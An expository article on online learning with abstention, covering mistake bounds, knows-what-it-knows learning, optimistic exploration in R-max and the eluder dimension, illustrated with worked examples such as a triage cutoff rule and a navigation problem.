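# Learning that abstains instead of erring: knows-what-it-knows learning, online abstention and errors with no maximum cost

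## What does it mean to learn online with the right to say "I don't know"?

Online learning is the part of machine-learning theory that studies algorithms which learn as they predict. The algorithm, called the learner, receives a case, gives an answer, finds out the right answer and goes on to the next case. Its answers count from the start, with no separate training period. In the classical version, the learner must make a prediction for every case. Abstention also allows it to answer "I don't know", written ⊥ in the literature, which usually means handing the case to someone else.

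*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) starts with the example of a general practitioner who sees a patient with unusual symptoms. The doctor can make a diagnosis that may be wrong, occasionally with catastrophic consequences, or refer the patient to a specialist, which almost certainly takes time and money. Several mathematical frameworks model this choice. They differ in how many errors they tolerate, how heavily they penalize abstaining and what the learner finds out afterwards. These differences matter most when a single error can exceed any maximum cost assumed in advance, because many of the theory's guarantees depend on such a maximum.

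### The protocol, with a triage rule

Suppose an emergency department gives each arriving patient a severity score from 1 to 7, and a program has to decide from the score alone whether the patient needs a doctor at once. Each round has the same steps:

1. A patient arrives and the learner receives the score, which is the input.
2. The learner answers "urgent", "not urgent" or ⊥.
3. The true label comes out, once a doctor has established whether the case was urgent.

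A *mistake* is a committed answer that turns out wrong, so an abstention never counts as one. The theory assumes nothing about which patients come or in what order, and its worst-case guarantees hold even if an adversary chooses each patient after seeing the learner's past answers.

If any sequence of labels were possible, the learner could infer nothing about the next patient from past ones. The theory therefore starts from a *hypothesis class* H, a set of candidate rules. Here H contains eight rules of the form "urgent if the score is at least j", with the cutoff j running from 1 to 8 (a cutoff of 8 makes nobody urgent). The problem is *realizable* if one rule in H labels every patient correctly. Realizability is a strong assumption because it fails if even two patients with the same score have different true labels.

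As labels arrive, the learner can discard every hypothesis that got one wrong. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) gives the standard terms. The *version space* is the set of hypotheses that agree with every label so far, and the *disagreement region* is the set of inputs that at least two of those hypotheses label differently. The learner can safely predict a label outside the disagreement region if the problem is realizable, but inside it the adversary can make either predicted label wrong.

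### Halving, and Littlestone's mistake trees

A simple way to limit mistakes when a learner may not abstain is the halving algorithm, which gives the answer that most hypotheses in the version space give. The table shows the algorithm running on four patients when the true cutoff is 3 and the learner answers "not urgent" in a tie.

| Score | Cutoffs still possible | Votes, urgent to not urgent | Answer | True label |
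|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 to 8 | 4 to 4 | not urgent | urgent (mistake) |
| 6 | 1 to 4 | 4 to 0 | urgent | urgent |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 2 to 2 | not urgent | not urgent |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 1 to 1 | not urgent | urgent (mistake) |

Only the cutoff 3 is left, so the learner will make no more mistakes. If it had abstained whenever the vote was split, it would have passed three of the four patients to the doctor and made no mistakes.

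*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) gives the full proof of the bound on halving, which is short. Whenever the learner is wrong, the majority was wrong, so the learner removes at least half of the version space, but never the true rule. A set of |H| rules can be halved at most log₂|H| times before one rule is left, so the algorithm makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. That is at most 3 mistakes for the eight triage rules and 19 for a million rules.

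However, the size of H is a crude measure of difficulty. Suppose a pharmacy knows that exactly one of 1,000 batches is contaminated. H then contains 1,000 candidate rules, so the halving bound is 9 mistakes. But a learner that answers "safe" until it is wrong makes at most one mistake, since that mistake identifies the batch. Littlestone found the exact measure by working out how many mistakes an adversary can force.

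A complete mistake tree for H is a binary tree whose branches all have the same length. Each internal node carries an input, the two edges below it carry the two possible labels, and for every path from the root to a leaf, some hypothesis in H agrees with all the labels along it. For the triage rules, the tree has score 4 at the root, scores 2 and 6 below it, and scores 1, 3, 5 and 7 below those. Each of its eight paths leads to a different one of the eight cutoffs. The adversary shows the learner a patient with the score at the root, declares the learner's answer wrong, moves down the edge with the other label and repeats. After three patients the learner has made three mistakes, and one triage rule in H still fits every label, so the adversary has kept within the rules.

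The *Littlestone dimension* of H, written Ldim(H), is the depth of the deepest complete mistake tree. It is 0 for a single hypothesis, and for a larger finite class it satisfies

Ldim(H) = 1 + maxₓ min_y Ldim({h in H : h(x) = y}),

where x runs over the disagreement region of H and y over the two labels. The adversary picks the input that leaves the most trouble behind, whichever label follows.

Littlestone also gave a learner that matches this number, the standard optimal algorithm. It splits the version space by the label each hypothesis gives to the current input, and answers with the label whose part has the larger Littlestone dimension. Suppose the version space has dimension d. The two parts cannot both have dimension d, because joining their trees under a new root would give a tree of depth d + 1. So the part that survives a mistake has a smaller dimension than d, and the algorithm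 makes at most Ldim(H) mistakes. Littlestone constructed a class of nine functions on which an adversary can force three mistakes from the halving algorithm but only two from the optimal one.

Exact values are known for only a few natural classes. A chain of c threshold rules has dimension log₂ c, rounded down. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, worked out the dimension for rules that fire when a reading lies inside a band, as many alarms do. On seven possible readings the dimension is 4, but an adversary can force five mistakes from the obvious program, which waits for its first positive case and then runs a binary search for each end of the band.

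A second measure, the *VC dimension* (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), will come up often. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that a hypothesis class *shatters*. A class shatters a set if, for every way of labelling the inputs in it, some hypothesis in the class produces that labelling.

The triage class has VC dimension 1, since no cutoff makes score 3 urgent and score 5 not urgent. VC dimension never exceeds Littlestone dimension, but the gap between them can be infinite. If scores could be any real number, the VC dimension would still be 1, but the adversary could always find another score between two surviving cutoffs and keep forcing mistakes forever. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, state that finite VC dimension is enough for learning when inputs are independent draws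 from one fixed distribution, while a finite worst-case mistake bound against an adversary requires finite Littlestone dimension.

### Regret, and what it leaves out

If no rule in H is always right, no finite mistake bound is possible, so theorists compare the learner with the best rule in H. *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) describes *regret* as how sorry the learner is, in retrospect, not to have followed the best hypothesis. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed hypothesis in hindsight. The usual goal is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that average regret per round goes to zero.

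This is impossible if the adversary can choose the label after seeing the answer. It could then make every answer wrong, while one of the two constant rules "always urgent" and "never urgent" would be right at least half the time. So the learner randomizes, and the adversary has to fix the label without knowing the outcome. The classic method gives a weight to each of N experts (hypotheses, protocols, any fixed sources of advice) and follows an expert drawn at random in proportion to the weights. Each time an expert makes a mistake, its weight shrinks by a constant factor. Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, give the standard guarantee that the method's expected regret is at most √(T ln N / 2).

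With 1,000 experts and a million rounds, this comes to about 1,858 more mistakes than the best expert makes, or under 0.2% of rounds. Over a hundred million rounds, the permitted excess falls to under 0.02% of rounds, but the number of extra mistakes rises to about 18,600, so the program may wrongly send more patients to the waiting room.

So far, each mistake has counted as a loss of 1. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the theorem for losses between 0 and a ceiling L, with the bound ln N/η + TL²η/8, where η is the learning rate that sets how fast weights shrink. The best choice of η gives a bound of L√(T ln N / 2). *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out that the bound grows in proportion to L, a factor its usual statement leaves out. If the worst triage error is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary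 one, the theorem guarantees only that the excess loss over a million patients is at most about 1.86 million, or nearly two ordinary errors per patient. If losses have no ceiling, the theorem gives no bound.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) conclude in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the goal of sublinear regret implicitly assumes that catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, is impossible. A low average error is a good target for a spam filter, whose errors are small and similar in size, but it does not protect the one patient whose case is unlike the rest.

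Littlestone's bound is stronger because it limits the total number of mistakes for all time, but it doesn't limit how much harm a mistake can do. Littlestone warned that the bound also doesn't show how early the mistakes will come, because an adversary can repeat one easy input any number of times before showing a new one. A triage program whose bound allows one more mistake may run for years without error and then make a mistake that kills a patient.

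### Three ways to account for abstention

Once the learner may answer ⊥ ("I don't know"), someone has to decide how much to penalize that answer. With no penalty, a program that always answered ⊥ would be perfect.

The strictest scheme is the "knows what it knows" (KWIK) framework, which Li, Littman and Walsh presented in *Knows What It Knows* (2008). The learner must be right whenever it makes a prediction and may abstain only a bounded number of times.

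A looser model allows the learner at most k mistakes over the whole run, and the goal is to find how few abstentions then suffice. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) introduced it in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* to connect the two older models. It reduces to the KWIK framework when k = 0 and to Littlestone's model when no abstentions are allowed. Zhang and Chaudhuri keep the limit on mistakes but count abstentions and mistakes together, as rounds without a correct answer.

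In the remaining scheme, a mistake adds 1 to the learner's loss and an abstention adds a fixed amount c, which is below one half. The learner tries to keep its total loss close to that of the best expert.

The choice of scheme can change which program is judged better. Suppose triage program A makes 2 mistakes and 40 referrals in a month, while program B makes no mistakes and 70 referrals. Under the KWIK rules, A has failed. With k = 2, both are acceptable, and A is better because it makes fewer referrals. If each referral counts as c = 0.1 of a mistake, A is also better, with a total loss of 6 against B's 7. But if a mistake is ten times as bad as the hospital first thought, c drops to 0.01, and B is better, with a loss of 0.7 against A's 2.4.

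The parameter c is the ratio of the loss from a referral to the loss from a mistake, and nobody can set that ratio when the loss from a mistake has no maximum. Allowing k mistakes removes the need for c, but each of those mistakes can still cause unlimited loss. Only a ban on mistakes makes the size of that loss irrelevant, and only while the ban's assumptions hold.

Variants differ in which abstentions they penalize. Blanchard and colleagues, for instance, penalize abstaining on inputs drawn at random from the normal stream, but not on inputs that an adversary has inserted.

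It also matters whether the learner sees the true label after abstaining. In triage it usually does, since the doctor who takes over the case finds out whether it was urgent. Sayedi and colleagues assume that the learner receives the label after every round, and so do Neu and Zhivotovskiy. In the KWIK framework the label comes only after ⊥, but the learner misses no information because its predictions are always correct when it commits to one. Li and colleagues also mention apple tasting, in which feedback comes only after one of the two predictions. For example, a hospital might closely examine only the patients it has marked urgent.

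Learning is harder when the learner doesn't see the correct label after abstaining, which Blanchard and colleagues call censored feedback. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent in this position, which sees only the results of its actions and cannot learn by abstaining. Suppose cutoffs 3 and 4 are both still possible and a patient arrives with a score of 3. If the learner abstains and never sees the outcome, both cutoffs remain in its version space. It will face the same choice with the next patient who scores 3, and can find out which cutoff is correct only by risking a mistake.

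## How does a learner that must never be wrong work?

A learner that must never be wrong can keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and answer only when they all agree. Two groups of researchers built learning models on this principle, twenty years apart. In the older model, the learner studies random examples and then outputs a finished program. In the newer one, knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) learning, the learner predicts as it learns, and an adversary may choose the inputs.

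### Reliable learning from random examples

*Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) starts from a model that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published in 1984. Valiant's learner receives labelled examples drawn at random from a fixed but unknown distribution, and outputs a rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule must be wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the same distribution. Theorists call this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A PAC rule does not indicate which inputs it gets wrong.

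Rivest and Sloan wanted a learning algorithm to produce a program that outputs "yes", "no" or "I don't know". They called the algorithm *reliable* if its program outputs "yes" only on positive cases and "no" only on negative ones. A program that always outputs "I don't know" meets this definition, so they also required that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program be useful, meaning that it abstains on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The program's "yes" and "no" answers are therefore correct even after an unlucky sample, though it may abstain more often.

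Rivest and Sloan's example was a simplified version of the US tax rules on who counts as a dependent, which combine conditions on support, income, age, family relationship and college attendance. A learner's examples will probably never include an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died. PAC learning lets the learner misclassify her because such cases hardly ever occur, but Rivest and Sloan wanted it to output "I don't know".

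Their method keeps a list of all the candidate rules that fit the examples, and the program answers only when the whole list agrees. If the true rule is on the list, a unanimous answer must be right. The number of examples needed follows from a short argument, given here for a single list of K candidates:

1. A candidate that is wrong on more than a fraction ε/K of inputs fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε/K)^m.
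2. With m = (K/ε)(ln K + ln(1/δ)) examples, the probability that any such candidate stays on the list is at most δ.
3. Otherwise, each remaining candidate differs from the true rule on at most ε/K of inputs, so the program abstains on at most ε of them.

For the eight triage rules, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 4,060 examples are enough.

For a complicated concept, a complete list of candidates would be far too long. Rivest and Sloan therefore relied on a teacher who breaks the concept into simple parts, such as "my child or my parent", and teaches one part per lesson. The learner keeps a separate list for each part. When the program abstains, the learner can use the lists to find which part caused it and ask the teacher for more help with that part.

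According to *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, 2019), researchers had mostly abandoned this model by the early 1990s, after Kivinen proved that even a class as simple as rectangles needs exponentially many examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener later revived the model under the name "perfect selective classification".

The limit on abstentions also depends on future inputs coming from the same distribution as the examples. If the distribution changes, the program's answers are still right, but it may abstain on nearly everything. An agent that explores its surroundings keeps changing the distribution, since each action affects what it sees next.

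### The KWIK definition

Li and colleagues designed the KWIK framework for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Several algorithms in this field, including R-max, track which quantities they have estimated accurately. Li and colleagues identified what these algorithms need from their predictions and defined it as a separate learning problem.

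The learner and the environment both know the hypothesis class H, an accuracy ε and a permitted failure probability δ. The environment picks a target function h* from H, and each round then goes as follows:

1. The environment chooses an input x, possibly the worst one for the learner.
2. The learner outputs either a prediction or ⊥.
3. A prediction must lie within ε of the correct output, y = h*(x). If a single prediction misses by more, the whole run counts as a failure.
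4. After ⊥, the learner observes the output, either exactly or with random noise. After a prediction it observes nothing.

An algorithm KWIK-learns H if each run fails with probability at most δ and contains at most B(ε, δ) abstentions. Ideally, the bound B is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H, such as the number of variables. The bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so a learner that has used up its abstentions must answer every later input correctly, however long the run.

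When the learner observes outputs exactly, ε and δ can both be zero in the algorithms below. With noisy observations, δ must be positive, because any finite number of observations can be misleading. This matters if the harm from an error has no upper limit, because even a one-in-a-million chance of a failed run then makes the expected loss unbounded.

The KWIK definition also covers a target outside H, which happens when the designer chose the wrong hypothesis class. The bound on abstentions must still hold, but the predictions no longer have to be accurate, so the learner will eventually stop abstaining even if its predictions are wrong.

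Any KWIK algorithm becomes a learner in Littlestone's model, with the same bound, if it guesses whenever it would have abstained. For yes-or-no labels, the KWIK bound is therefore never smaller than the Littlestone dimension, and for some classes it is exponentially larger.

### Memorization and enumeration

The simplest KWIK algorithm is memorization. The learner abstains the first time it meets an input, stores the output and repeats it whenever the same input returns. If X is the set of possible inputs, it abstains at most |X| times. Memorization works for any function, provided that the same input always has the same output, but the learner cannot use what it learns about one input to predict the output for another.

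The enumeration algorithm uses the hypothesis class. It keeps track of the version space and handles each input in three steps:

1. It works out the output that each hypothesis in the version space gives for the input.
2. If all the outputs are the same, it predicts that output.
3. If they differ, it abstains, observes the true output and removes every hypothesis that gave a different one.

The algorithm predicts only when all the remaining hypotheses agree, and the target is always among them, so every prediction is right. When the algorithm abstains, the hypotheses disagree and at least one is wrong, so each abstention removes at least one hypothesis. The version space starts with |H| hypotheses and never falls below one, so the algorithm abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

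For the eight triage rules the bound is 7, and an adversary can force the learner to reach it. Suppose nobody is urgent, so the true cutoff is 8, and patients arrive with scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 7. Each "not urgent" label removes exactly one cutoff, so the learner has to refer all seven patients. The halving algorithm makes at most three mistakes on the same class. Memorization would also need seven referrals here, so knowing the hypothesis class doesn't reduce the number of referrals in the worst case.

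Li and colleagues give an example in which it saves a great deal. A bar has n regular patrons. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is in the bar, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner sees which patrons are in tonight and predicts whether there will be a fight, without being told who the instigator and the peacemaker are.

There are 2^n possible groups of patrons, so memorization may abstain 2^n times. Enumeration considers only the n(n − 1) possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. Each abstention rules out at least one pair, and one pair must remain, so enumeration abstains at most n(n − 1) − 1 times. With 20 patrons, the bounds are 1,048,576 for memorization and 379 for enumeration.

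Enumeration can learn much faster than its bound guarantees. Suppose the patrons are Ann, Bob, Cal and Dee, which gives 12 possible pairs. If a fight breaks out when only Ann and Bob are in the bar, the instigator must be one of them and the peacemaker must be Cal or Dee, so four pairs remain. If another fight breaks out when only Ann and Cal are there, Ann must be the instigator and Dee the peacemaker. Even before it has seen anything, the learner can predict that there will be no fight when all four patrons are in the bar, because the peacemaker is there.

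These guarantees fail if the true rule is missing from H. Suppose the triage learner has seen that score 4 is not urgent and score 5 is, which leaves only the cutoff 5. If patients with a score of 3 are urgent because of some condition that the score measures badly, the program sends them all to the waiting room. Under the KWIK protocol it receives labels only after abstaining, and with one cutoff left it never abstains, so it gets no labels that could correct it. Enumeration can detect a wrong hypothesis class only if a label received after an abstention leaves the version space empty.

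### Learning with infinitely many hypotheses

The enumeration bound is useless when H is infinite, but some infinite classes have enough structure that a KWIK learner can learn them with very few abstentions. One is the class of linear functions f(x) = w · x, where the input x is a list of d numbers and w is an unknown list of d weights.

The learner stores each input whose output it has observed. Suppose it has seen output y₁ for x₁ and y₂ for x₂, and now receives the input 2x₁ − x₂. The output must be 2y₁ − y₂ whatever the weights are, so the learner can predict it without knowing them. In general, it answers if the new input is a linear combination of stored inputs and abstains otherwise. Every abstention adds an input that is linearly independent of the earlier ones. A d-dimensional space contains at most d linearly independent inputs, so the learner abstains at most d times.

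Another example is the planar-distance problem. There is an unknown point c in the plane, and for each input point the learner has to predict its distance from c. Three abstentions are enough:

1. The learner abstains on the first input and observes the distance, which places c somewhere on a circle around that input.
2. It abstains on the next different input and obtains another circle. The two circles cross in at most two points, so at most two candidates for c are left.
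3. It abstains on the first input that is at different distances from the two candidates. The answer identifies c.

Suppose c is at (3, 4). The learner observes that c is at distance 5 from both (0, 0) and (6, 0), which leaves two candidates, (3, 4) and (3, −4). If the next input is (3, 0), the learner can safely answer 4, because both candidates are at that distance. It can also answer safely for any other point on the line through the first two inputs, because the candidates are equally far from each such point. For the input (3, 1) the candidates give 3 and 5, so the learner abstains once more, observes 3 and concludes that c is (3, 4).

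However many points on that line an adversary supplied, the learner could answer all of them correctly without knowing which candidate was right. A KWIK learner only has to recognize the inputs on which its remaining uncertainty affects the answer, not identify the target. In d dimensions the same method needs d + 1 abstentions.

### Combining learners

The union algorithm is for cases where the designer knows that one of k classes contains the target, but not which one. It runs a KWIK learner for each class at once. If any learner abstains, the algorithm also abstains and passes the observed output to the learners that abstained. If all the learners predict the same output, the algorithm gives that output. If their predictions differ, it abstains, observes the output and discards every learner that predicted wrongly.

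Its answers are right because the learner for the correct class stays in the running and a prediction has to be unanimous. Each abstention has one of two causes. Either a learner abstained, which can happen at most B₁ + … + B_k times in total, or learners disagreed, in which case at least one is discarded, and that can happen at most k − 1 times. The bound is therefore

B = (k − 1) + B₁ + … + B_k.

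(Li and colleagues print the first term as 1 − k, but their proof gives k − 1.)

This explains the odd rule about targets outside H. All but one of the k learners may be working with the wrong class, and if any of them could abstain forever, there would be no limit on how often the combined learner abstains.

In Li and colleagues' worked example, the output is either the distance |x − c| from an unknown point c on a line or a linear function mx + b. Each class has a KWIK bound of 2, so the bound for their union is 5.

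| Input | Distance learner | Linear learner | Combined answer | Observed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | 2 |
| 8 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | 4 |
| 1 | 3 (c = 4) | 5/3 (m = 1/3, b = 4/3) | ⊥ | 3 |

After two observations, each learner has found the only function in its class that fits and is ready to answer. The linear learner is wrong because its class does not contain the target function, and its own data could not have revealed this. The disagreement between the two learners exposes the error before the combined learner answers. In this case, the combined learner abstains three times and then uses the distance function alone. If neither class had contained the target, the two learners might have agreed on a wrong answer.

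### The cheapest path

Li and colleagues introduced their framework with a navigation problem that shows why an agent that acts on its predictions needs to know which of them are guesses. The agent repeatedly travels through a graph from a start to a goal by one of three paths. Each edge has a known list of three numbers, and the cost of crossing it is the dot product of that list with fixed weights. The agent doesn't know the weights, which are [1, 2, 0], but it observes the cost of each edge it crosses.

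Every path has four edges with the list [1, 1, 1], which cost 3 each. The paths differ in their other edges:

| Path | Other edges | Cost if the weights were [1, 1, 1] | What the KWIK learner can infer after one trip on the middle path | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] twice | 14 | ⊥ | 12 |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 | 14 |

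(The paper at first gives the cost of the bottom path as 15, but its own calculation later comes to 14.)

An agent that knows nothing about the weights might begin with the middle path, which has the fewest edges. It observes that an edge with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with features [1, 0, 0] costs 1. If it fits weights in the usual way, [1, 1, 1] is a natural choice because it matches every observation. With those weights, the middle path appears to have the lowest cost, so the agent takes it again, sees the same costs and has no reason to change its estimate. Every trip therefore costs 13, although another path costs 12.

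The KWIK learner for linear functions instead combines the same two observations. The list [0, 1, 1] equals [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0], so the edge it describes must cost 3 − 1 = 2, and the bottom path must cost 14. But no linear combination of the observed lists gives [0, 0, 1], so the learner returns ⊥ for the edges found only on the top path.

The agent then provisionally assumes that these edges cost nothing, which makes the top path look worth trying. On the second trip it finds that the assumption is correct. It now has three linearly independent observations, so it can work out all the weights, and it takes the top path from then on. In general, every trip either follows a cheapest path or reveals the cost of a new linearly independent list. The agent therefore takes an overly expensive path at most d times, which is three times here.

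### From KWIK predictions to efficient exploration

The same reasoning works when actions have random results. Reinforcement-learning theory usually describes the world as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state.

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, gave an algorithm for learning to act in such a world. It marks every combination of state and action as "unknown" at the start. In its model, an unknown action earns the largest possible reward, R_max, and leads to an imaginary state where every action earns R_max for ever. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

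1. It computes the plan that would earn the most over the next T steps if the model were true.
2. It follows the plan and records the rewards and the states that result.
3. Once it has tried an action in some state often enough, it marks that combination as "known", replaces the imaginary transition with the observed frequencies and makes a new plan.

The algorithm never has to decide whether to explore or to use what it has already learned. If the plan is unlikely to reach an unknown combination, the model is accurate along the way. The plan must then be nearly optimal in the real world too, because the model never makes an alternative look much worse than it is. If the plan has a good chance of reaching an unknown combination, the agent has a good chance of gaining an observation there. The agent needs only a limited number of observations before everything is known, so it can't keep performing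 badly forever.

Brafman and Tennenholtz proved a guarantee for R-max in worlds with N states and k actions. It compares R-max with policies (rules for choosing actions) whose average reward is guaranteed to come within ε of its long-run value after time T. With probability at least 1 − δ, R-max achieves an expected average reward within 2ε of the best that such policies can achieve, after a number of steps polynomial in N, k, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. The proof covers games against an opponent, which include ordinary Markov decision processes as a special case.

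KWIK learning generalizes this method, which no longer needs a separate table entry for each state and action. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison state the result in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*. If both the transition probabilities and the rewards are KWIK-learnable, an agent can plan with the learners' predictions and treat each ⊥ as a move to an imaginary state with reward R_max. With high probability, this agent takes only a polynomial number of steps that are significantly worse than optimal. The number of abstentions limits the amount of exploration, so a world with a simple structure takes less time to learn. In the navigation problem, for example, the agent needs three independent observations no matter how many edges the graph has.

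### Why this agent is drawn to the unknown

R-max needs accurate predictions wherever its model marks outcomes as known, and a KWIK learner provides them. But the guarantee covers only predictions. An agent that never makes a false prediction can still do serious harm, because it seeks out actions whose outcomes it can't predict.

In triage, when the learner outputs ⊥, a doctor sees the patient. Zhang and Chaudhuri envisage the same arrangement for credit-card fraud and medical diagnosis, where a human looks more closely at the cases on which the learner abstains. In R-max, nobody takes over, so the agent gets the missing label by taking the action itself and bears the consequences.

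A change to the navigation problem shows the danger. Suppose the true weights are [1, −998, 1000]. On its first trip along the middle path, the agent observes the same costs as before, 3 and 1. The KWIK learner again returns ⊥ for [0, 0, 1], and the agent again assumes that this edge costs nothing and tries the top path, but now the trip costs 2,012. This cost has no upper limit, because 1000 can be replaced with any larger number, and −998 with a number that keeps their sum at 2, without changing what the agent sees beforehand.

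If the designer knew that no weight was negative, the third weight could be at most 2 and the top path could cost at most 16. Exploration would then be a reasonable gamble, but only because the maximum cost was known in advance. R-max depends on such a maximum throughout. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that all rewards lie between 0 and a known R_max, so a single step can never lose more than R_max. They believed, however, that the algorithm could work without knowing R_max in advance.

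They also acknowledge a limit of their guarantee. They describe a starting state in which one action is right and any other leads to a state of very low value. Without prior knowledge, no learner could be expected to choose correctly the first time. They therefore measure a policy by its value from the worst starting state, which means an agent isn't penalized for falling into a trap on its first step if it acts as well as possible from there. They consider their results interesting mainly for worlds in which every state can be reached from every other.

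R-max also doesn't necessarily give up on an action after one bad experience. It records the observed reward at once, but in its model the action still leads to the imaginary state until the agent has tried it often enough. Brafman and Tennenholtz's formula requires more than (4NT·R_max/ε)³ trials. With ten states, T = 10 and ε equal to a tenth of R_max, that is 64 billion trials of one action in one state. This number comes from a worst-case proof, and a practical program would use a far smaller one, but even one trial is too many if the action is fatal.

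A designer can use the same KWIK learner in the opposite way by having the agent treat ⊥ as the worst possible outcome. In the navigation problem, the agent would then stay on the middle path forever. Each trip would have a cost of 13 when it might have been 12, but the cost would never be 2,012. Walsh and colleagues call this pessimism "catastrophic" for an agent that learns alone, because the agent would never explore the places it needs to learn about. They accept it when a teacher can demonstrate what the agent won't try. Their example is a combination lock with n binary switches, which an agent might need 2^n attempts to open by itself but can learn to open from one demonstration. Without a teacher, a cautious agent stays safe but doesn't learn about what it avoids, and it needs at least one course of action that it already knows to be safe.

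## Which hypothesis classes can be learned with no mistakes?

The enumeration algorithm works for every finite hypothesis class, but its bound of |H| − 1 abstentions is a poor measure of how hard a class is to learn. The class of linear functions of d variables is infinite, yet a learner needs at most d abstentions to learn it. The Littlestone dimension determines the mistake bound of any class, but no comparable quantity was known for KWIK bounds. Li, Littman and Walsh had to prove a separate bound for each class they studied, and they listed the search for such a "dimension" as an open problem.

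Such a number exists for yes-or-no labels observed without noise. It is a special case of the extended Littlestone dimension ELdim(H, k), which Zhang and Chaudhuri defined for learners that may make k mistakes. The KWIK framework is the case k = 0, where the definition is very simple. Researchers who study exploration call this number the *eluder dimension*.

### The longest run of forced abstentions

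ELdim(H, 0) is the length of the longest sequence of labelled inputs in which, for each new input, some hypotheses in H that fit the earlier labels give different labels.

For the eight triage rules, one such sequence is the seven non-urgent patients, with scores from 1 to 7, that the enumeration algorithm had to refer. Other sequences are shorter. For example, if a patient with score 4 is urgent, one with score 2 is not and one with score 3 is, only the cutoff 3 is left after three patients. ELdim(H, 0) is the length of the longest such sequence, which is 7.

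A recursive formula gives the same number. A class with one hypothesis has ELdim 0, and for a larger finite class

ELdim(H, 0) = 1 + maxₓ max_y ELdim({h in H : h(x) = y}, 0),

where x runs over the disagreement region of H and y over the two labels. The only difference from the formula for the Littlestone dimension is that the second "max" was a "min" there. A learner that has to predict can choose the label that would leave more trouble behind, so that the adversary can make it wrong only by giving the other label. A learner that abstains has no such influence, and the adversary is free to give whichever label leaves more trouble.

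The length of the longest sequence is a lower bound on the number of abstentions because the adversary can present that sequence. At each input, two hypotheses consistent with the earlier labels disagree, so the adversary can make either prediction wrong. A learner that must never be wrong therefore has to abstain on every input in the sequence.

ELdim(H, 0) is also an upper bound. The enumeration algorithm abstains only when the input lies in the current disagreement region. The inputs on which it abstains, with their labels, form a sequence of the kind whose maximum length is ELdim(H, 0), so it abstains at most ELdim(H, 0) times. For every binary class, no learner that is never wrong can guarantee fewer abstentions than enumeration. The bound of |H| − 1 on its abstentions is loose for some classes.

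The KWIK definition also lets a run fail with a small probability δ, but this barely reduces the number of abstentions. For each input in the longest sequence, two hypotheses that the learner cannot yet tell apart disagree on the label. If the learner predicts either label with probability greater than δ, its failure probability exceeds δ when the other hypothesis is the target. It must therefore abstain on each input with probability at least 1 − 2δ. With δ = 0.05, it still abstains on at least 90% of the sequence on average.

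### A binary class must be finite

Suppose ELdim(H, 0) = m. A decision tree then shows how large H can be:

1. Put any input from the disagreement region of H at the root.
2. Split the hypotheses into two groups by the label they give to that input.
3. Do the same with each group until every group contains one hypothesis.

Each path down the tree is a sequence of the kind that ELdim(H, 0) measures, so no path has more than m steps. A binary tree of depth m has at most 2^m leaves. Every hypothesis ends at its own leaf, so |H| is at most 2^m. Together with the enumeration bound, this gives

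log₂|H| ≤ ELdim(H, 0) ≤ |H| − 1.

A binary class therefore has a finite KWIK bound exactly when the class is finite. For a class of a million rules, the bound is between 20 and 999,999.

Hanneke (2024) published these inequalities in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension* and remarked that the proof is simple but nobody seemed to have noticed the lower bound before. His proof follows a single path through the tree. At each input, the adversary gives the label that at least half of the surviving hypotheses predict, so it takes at least log₂|H| labels to reduce the class to one hypothesis. If H is infinite, at least one of the two labels always leaves infinitely many hypotheses, so the sequence can continue forever. Hanneke and Xu (2024) also prove in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* that a class has an endless sequence of this kind if and only if it is infinite.

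Every finite part of the endless sequence fits some hypothesis in H, but there may be no hypothesis that fits all of it. Suppose the urgency cutoff can be any whole number, and patients arrive with scores 1, 2, 3 and so on, none of them urgent. The learner abstains forever, but no cutoff fits the whole sequence. If the adversary has to fix the cutoff beforehand, the learner will eventually stop abstaining. Even then, no single bound on the number of abstentions holds for every run, because the cutoff can be arbitrarily large.

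### From parities to singletons

The gap between log₂|H| and |H| − 1 is enormous, and some classes lie at each end.

The parities are at the lower end. Suppose a lamp has n switches, some of which are connected to it, and the lamp is on when an odd number of the connected switches are up. The learner sees the positions of the switches and has to predict whether the lamp is on. There are 2^n possible wirings.

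Suppose the lamp was on when only switches 1 and 2 were up, and off when only 2 and 3 were up. The first observation shows that exactly one of switches 1 and 2 is connected. The second shows that switches 2 and 3 are either both connected or both unconnected. So exactly one of switches 1 and 3 is connected, and the lamp must be on when only those two are up. The learner can predict this without knowing which of the three switches are connected.

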